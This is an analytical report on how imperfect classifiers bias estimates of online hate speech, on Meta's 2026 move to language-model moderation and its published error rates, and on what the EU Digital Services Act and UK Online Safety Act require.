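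The choice between assuming stable error rates and assuming stable calibration can affect the estimate more than the data do. Suppose the flagged share rises from 2.2% to 3.0% in the month of the Harbour Party's election. If error rates are stable, the true share has risen from 0.26% to 1.28%, almost five times as much. If calibration is stable, 9% of flagged posts are still hateful, and the true share has risen only to 0.33%. The first estimate is right if hate increased while people expressed it in the same way as before. The second is closer if the extra flags come from a general rise in heated posts that the classifier tends to flag. Both are too high if the new posts are just ordinary swearing about politicians. Deciding between these explanations requires new labels.

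Wu and Resnick tested how much a wrong assumption costs with simulated data. They calibrated a strong and a weak classifier on up to 2,000 labelled items from a set of 20,000, then estimated the share of positive items in a second set of 20,000 where the mixture had changed:

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | Share in first set | Share in second set | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
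|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 20% | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 20% | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration | Strong | 23% | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration | Weak | 31% | 33% | 98% | 33% |

Both classifiers gave good estimates under the right assumption. Under the wrong one, the strong classifier was off by a few points, while the weak one either missed a tripling or showed one that had not happened. Wrongly assuming stable error rates exaggerates changes, and wrongly assuming stable calibration understates them. Hate speech researchers usually have something closer to the weak classifier, and hate is much rarer than the positive items in these simulations. They should therefore calculate both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

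Wu and Resnick used Perspective's scores in this way to track comments on news topics throughout 2022, after calibrating the scores on comments that crowd workers had labelled from August 2021. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. These estimates are much less fragile than the 0.26% in the example because toxicity is far more common than hate speech. But the labels were already several months old when 2022 began, and new topics may have changed how accurate the calibration was.

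### Merging classes

Another way to get usable counts from an imperfect classifier is to have it distinguish fewer classes. Evkoski and colleagues therefore merged inappropriate, offensive and violent tweets into a single unacceptable class. On the test tweets, their model's F1 was 0.71 for this class, against 0.26 for violent tweets alone. Two annotators had an F1 of 0.75 with each other for the unacceptable class, though on a set of tweets with a higher proportion of hate speech.

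Merging the offensive, vulgar and violent categories makes the labels more reliable, but the results then mostly describe who posts insults and contempt. Of the 1.8 million original tweets that the model labelled unacceptable, 94% are offensive, 5% are merely vulgar and fewer than 1% are violent. The merged results can't be used to identify the accounts that call for violence, which may be quite different from those that post insults.

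Evkoski and colleagues grouped accounts into communities according to who retweeted whom. One right-leaning community of moderate size posted about 60% of all unacceptable tweets. At the end of 2020, the model labelled 51% of this community's tweets unacceptable, compared with 23% for each of two others, the largest left-leaning community and the community around SDS, the main governing party. The researchers report how well the model agrees with annotators overall, but not for each community.

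The overall scores allow a rough correction. They imply that about a third of the labels on the test tweets were unacceptable. If the model's precision and recall were equal, it found 71% of the unacceptable tweets and wrongly flagged 14% of the acceptable ones. If the false alarm rate differs between communities, the corrected shares are:

| False alarm rate in the community | Community with 51% flagged | Community with 23% flagged |
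|---|---|---|
| 9% | 68% | 23% |
| 14% | 65% | 16% |
| 19% | 62% | 8% |

The main finding still holds. The model would have to wrongly flag 47% of the right-leaning community's acceptable tweets for that community to post no more unacceptable tweets than one with a corrected share of 16%. It is hard to believe that the model's error rate differs that much between communities, even if the model has learned to associate some of the right-leaning community's favourite topics with abuse.

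It is much less certain that the left-leaning and SDS communities post unacceptable tweets equally often. If the model's false alarm rate were 9% in one community and 19% in the other, the true shares of unacceptable tweets would be 23% and 8%, even though the model flags both equally often. The finding that the SDS community posted fewer unacceptable tweets after its party entered government in March 2020 is uncertain for the same reason. Its members presumably began to write about different subjects, which may have changed the model's error rate.

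Twitter's account suspensions offer some outside support for Evkoski and colleagues' model. Among the 890 most influential accounts, the suspended ones posted the highest share of unacceptable tweets, over 50%. But only 32 were suspended, and 25 of those belonged to the right-leaning community, so this is a weak test of whether the model treats communities alike.

A direct test would take little labelling because unacceptable tweets are so common. If annotators labelled 1,000 random tweets from each community without knowing which community each tweet came from, the margin of error on each community's share of unacceptable tweets would be about three percentage points. At 36 seconds per label, this would take ten hours per community.

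## How do platforms use these systems in 2026, and what does the law require?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies to review content (Meta, 2026). The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Accenture is one of the outside companies that supply reviewers.

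In 2025, language models took over about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Other platforms have moved in the same direction. Tonneau and colleagues cite a Reuters report that TikTok's owner cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 as it shifted towards AI moderation.

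Meta says people will still write its policies, train and evaluate its systems, and make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Its examples do not include appeals over a single removed post.

Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its previous coverage was about 80 languages, and that it will switch to them only where they consistently beat its current methods. Its early results are impressive but do not cover hate speech. The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught. Success against scams is weak evidence of success against hate speech, because a fake shop has a suspicious web address and implausible prices, while a joke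 about tipping people into the harbour may contain no such clues.

### Can anyone check the 13% figure?

Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that, in the latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta had already given the Financial Times the same two figures, so either the results had not changed since then or both statements refer to the same tests.

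The gain in precision may be small. If reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 90 of the removals are wrong, their precision is 91%. With 13% fewer wrong removals and 10% more correct ones, the systems would make 78 wrong removals and 1,001 correct ones, raising precision to 92.8%. If "mistakes" also includes violating posts that reviewers left up, the effect on precision could be larger or smaller.

Systems can also be better than people on average but worse in one class. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 decisions concern hate speech, and people get 10% of decisions wrong in every class. They make 10,000 mistakes, 500 of them on hate speech. If the systems make 16% fewer mistakes on everything else, they can make 720 mistakes on hate speech, 44% more than people, and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta would need to publish results for each class before anyone could tell whether the systems are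 better at hate speech.

The reference labels matter just as much. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is sensible, but for readers to judge the results, Meta would also have to disclose how often those reviewers agree with each other, whether they see the whole thread, and whether they decide before seeing the AI's answer. The Decoder reports that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so the comparison would miss any errors those reviewers share with the experienced ones.

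Results by language are necessary because public classifiers perform so differently across languages, and because Meta now claims to cover nearly all of them. Strong results in English and Spanish could keep the average high despite a poor result in Amharic.

Rare classes need separate results from a large enough sample. Suppose reviewers find half of all threats and the systems find 10% more, or 55%. If reviewers and systems judged different posts, a study would need about 1,560 threats for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a sample of 60 threats, the systems would find only three more than the reviewers, and chance could easily produce that gap.

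Neither Meta's statement nor its March announcement contains any of these details. Shortly after the announcement, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for similar information. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. They also saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. In October, the Board began wider research and asked for public comments so that it could advise the whole industry. Its guidance will cover free expression, reducing harm and human rights standards, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*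 (2026).

### Published error rates

Meta first reported the global precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake.

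These figures combine all of Meta's policies, including nudity and scams, so they do not conflict with the low precision of public classifiers on hate speech. Meta can also choose to remove only the posts it is surest about.

Meta also states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. A platform that never removed anything would score 0%, so a low rate does not show that removals are accurate. People posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% would still mean more than a hundred million wrongful removals. The rate can also jump suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025.

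Meta does not publish its recall for hate speech, which it now calls hateful conduct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, the amount of content that Meta acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. The proactive rate is the share of the content acted on that Meta found before anyone reported it, and readers can easily mistake it for recall. If people post 1,000 hateful comments and a platform removes 50, 48 of them before anyone reports them, the proactive rate is 96%, although 95% of the hateful comments are still online. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

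The number of restored posts understates the errors because many people never appeal. Prevalence is a better measure, but it depends on how people label the sample. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in reviewer training and workflow. It has since started using AI to help measure prevalence and credits language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026. Unless people labelled the sample independently, the AI may have changed both the amount of nudity and how Meta counted it.

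### Complaints about wrongful removal

Accounts from inside Meta are much less positive than its test results. Several employees told the Guardian that mass layoffs had accompanied the move to AI. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Guardian, quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also said that the systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often remove legitimate posts, and that it is now harder for users to get mistakes corrected.

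Staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs have reasons to be critical, and a few anonymous accounts cannot establish an error rate. But these accounts do not contradict the 13% figure, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still make more on nuanced posts. A mistake also does more harm when fewer people are available to correct it.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month, but this count also depends on how many people know about the group and report to it. Meta denies that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation, and says users can appeal.

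Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions in autumn 2026 on the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the US protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Nothing published about these cases shows that a hate speech classifier was responsible, but they do show that automated mistakes can restrict political speech during an election.

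In two 2026 articles, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group that has criticised automated moderation for years, argues that the errors fall disproportionately on journalists, activists and marginalised groups. As one example, it cites internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, according to which Meta's algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time" and missed hate speech in many cases. If 77% of the deleted Arabic posts were harmless, precision was 23%. The figure predates the new language models, so it is a reason to test them in Arabic rather than evidence that they fail there.

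EFF also points to the loss of evidence. People who document war crimes post violent and extremist material to expose it, and a classifier that cannot distinguish exposure from support will remove both. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes has disappeared this way.

EFF accepts some automation, acknowledging that software can spare reviewers from traumatic work and might become more precise. It asks companies to use automated tools to help human moderators rather than replace them, to audit the tools regularly for bias, and to have people decide every appeal.

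### Hate speech that stays online

The best evidence on how much hate speech platforms leave up is the 2026 audit of Twitter. Five months after the day they sampled, Tonneau and colleagues checked which tweets were still available:

| Eight language samples | Tweets | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 646 | 20.4% |
| Violent hate | 60 | 20.0% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |
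| Scams | 147 | 56.5% |

Of the hateful tweets, 8.6% were missing because Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and the data do not show whether Twitter or the author deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

Harmless tweets disappear too, so the researchers compared each category with neutral tweets, adjusting for language, account and type of tweet. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points more likely, but hateful tweets were 0.2 points more likely, which is no detectable difference. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of other users.

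There was no sign that Twitter removed violent hate more often than other hate, but the evidence is thin. Of the 60 violent tweets, 12 were gone, so the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. The comparison with non-violent hate could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more, so Twitter may have removed violent hate somewhat more often. It clearly did not treat violent hate as it treated scams. In the four country samples, one of 23 violent tweets was gone.

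Twitter also did not remove hateful tweets more often when they had more likes and replies. In the language samples, the most popular hateful tweets were slightly less likely to disappear, while the country samples showed no significant effect.

The audit sampled one day on Twitter, about five weeks before the company changed owners, so it is not evidence about X today or about Meta's new systems. But it helps show how small a gain Meta's "10% more violations" could be. If a platform removes 20% of hateful posts, finding 10% more raises its recall to only 22%.

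CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, worries about this kind of failure. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), its submission to the Oversight Board, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Adolf Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice box emoji, which is code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A text-only model would receive only the number and the emoji, not the video.

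CyberWell also argues that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, and that the systems need to check usernames, comments and audio as well as posts. Campaigners choose their examples, so the examples cannot show how common such failures are. The audit's finding on popular tweets is consistent with the complaint about large accounts, but the researchers measured reactions to each tweet and did not test whether Twitter was more lenient with its biggest accounts.

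CyberWell and EFF could both be right about the same platform, because a classifier that ranks Arabic posts poorly will delete harmless ones and also miss hate speech. A badly chosen threshold, by contrast, reduces one group's problem while making the other's worse. Both groups want better handling of context and more human oversight.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish information about their automated moderation tools and to let people challenge moderation decisions. It sets no minimum accuracy for the tools.

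Under Article 15, all but the smallest platforms must report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation. They must describe the tools and their precise purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and list any safeguards. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the indicators down by each official language of the member states. The breakdown need not cover Arabic or Indonesian, in which public classifiers ranked hateful tweets badly, because neither is an official language of a member state.

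The Act does not define the indicators, so a platform can choose flattering ones. Suppose 90 of its 1,000 automated removals are wrong and 30 of those are reversed on appeal. If the platform counts only reversed decisions as errors, it will report an error rate of 3% instead of 9%. An error rate for removals also leaves out the posts that the tool missed.

The rules on appeals are more specific. Suppose Facebook removes the comment about tipping Harbour Party voters into the harbour and the commenter lives in the EU. Article 17 of the Act requires Facebook to give reasons and to state whether it used automated means to find the comment or to reach the decision. Article 20 gives the commenter at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and Facebook may not reach it by automated means alone. If Facebook leaves the comment up,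 anyone who reported it can complain under the same rules.

The law is less clear about how much supervision is enough. A reviewer who approves hundreds of an AI's recommendations an hour might satisfy the law's wording without catching many of the AI's mistakes. But Meta cannot leave appeals about individual posts entirely to AI in the EU, even though its March announcement did not list them among the decisions people will still make.

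Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission issued the first in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations on its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern the accuracy of X's moderation. As of 2026, a separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open.

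### What the UK's Online Safety Act penalises

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 penalises platforms for failing to meet their duties, not for each illegal post they miss. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, minimise the time such content stays up, and quickly remove any illegal content once they know about it. The most serious kinds include threats to kill and stirring up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexual orientation. Much of what annotators label offensive or even hateful is legal in the UK, so these duties do not apply to it.

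Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Tonneau and colleagues report that Meta has gone to the High Court to challenge how the penalties are calculated.

Platforms must judge whether a post is illegal using all the relevant information reasonably available to them. The Act allows for differences between human moderators and automated systems in deciding what is reasonable, but a platform that holds the whole thread would have some difficulty defending a tool that reads only one comment.

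The Act also requires platforms to have particular regard to freedom of expression and to let users complain about removals. Unlike the EU's law, it does not prohibit platforms from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. EFF asks lawmakers not to make automated moderation compulsory in effect. The Act's duty to minimise how long illegal posts stay up comes close to doing so, because a platform with billions of posts cannot meet it without classifiers.

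### Do fines change what platforms remove?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the Digital Services Act has largely replaced, required platforms to remove illegal content, with fines of up to €50 million. It was in force when the audit's tweets appeared, yet only 16% of the hateful German tweets were gone after five months, compared with 20% across all eight languages. The audit could reliably detect only differences of 18 points or more between languages, so the law may have had a modest effect. The authorities used the law mainly to punish procedural failures, fining Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints and Telegram about €5 million for lacking a reporting channel and a legal representative in Germany.

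Tonneau and colleagues argue that the maximum fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets would cost 1.3% of revenue a year. A purely profit-driven company would spend that much only if it otherwise expected at least a one-in-eight chance each year of a fine of 10% of revenue.
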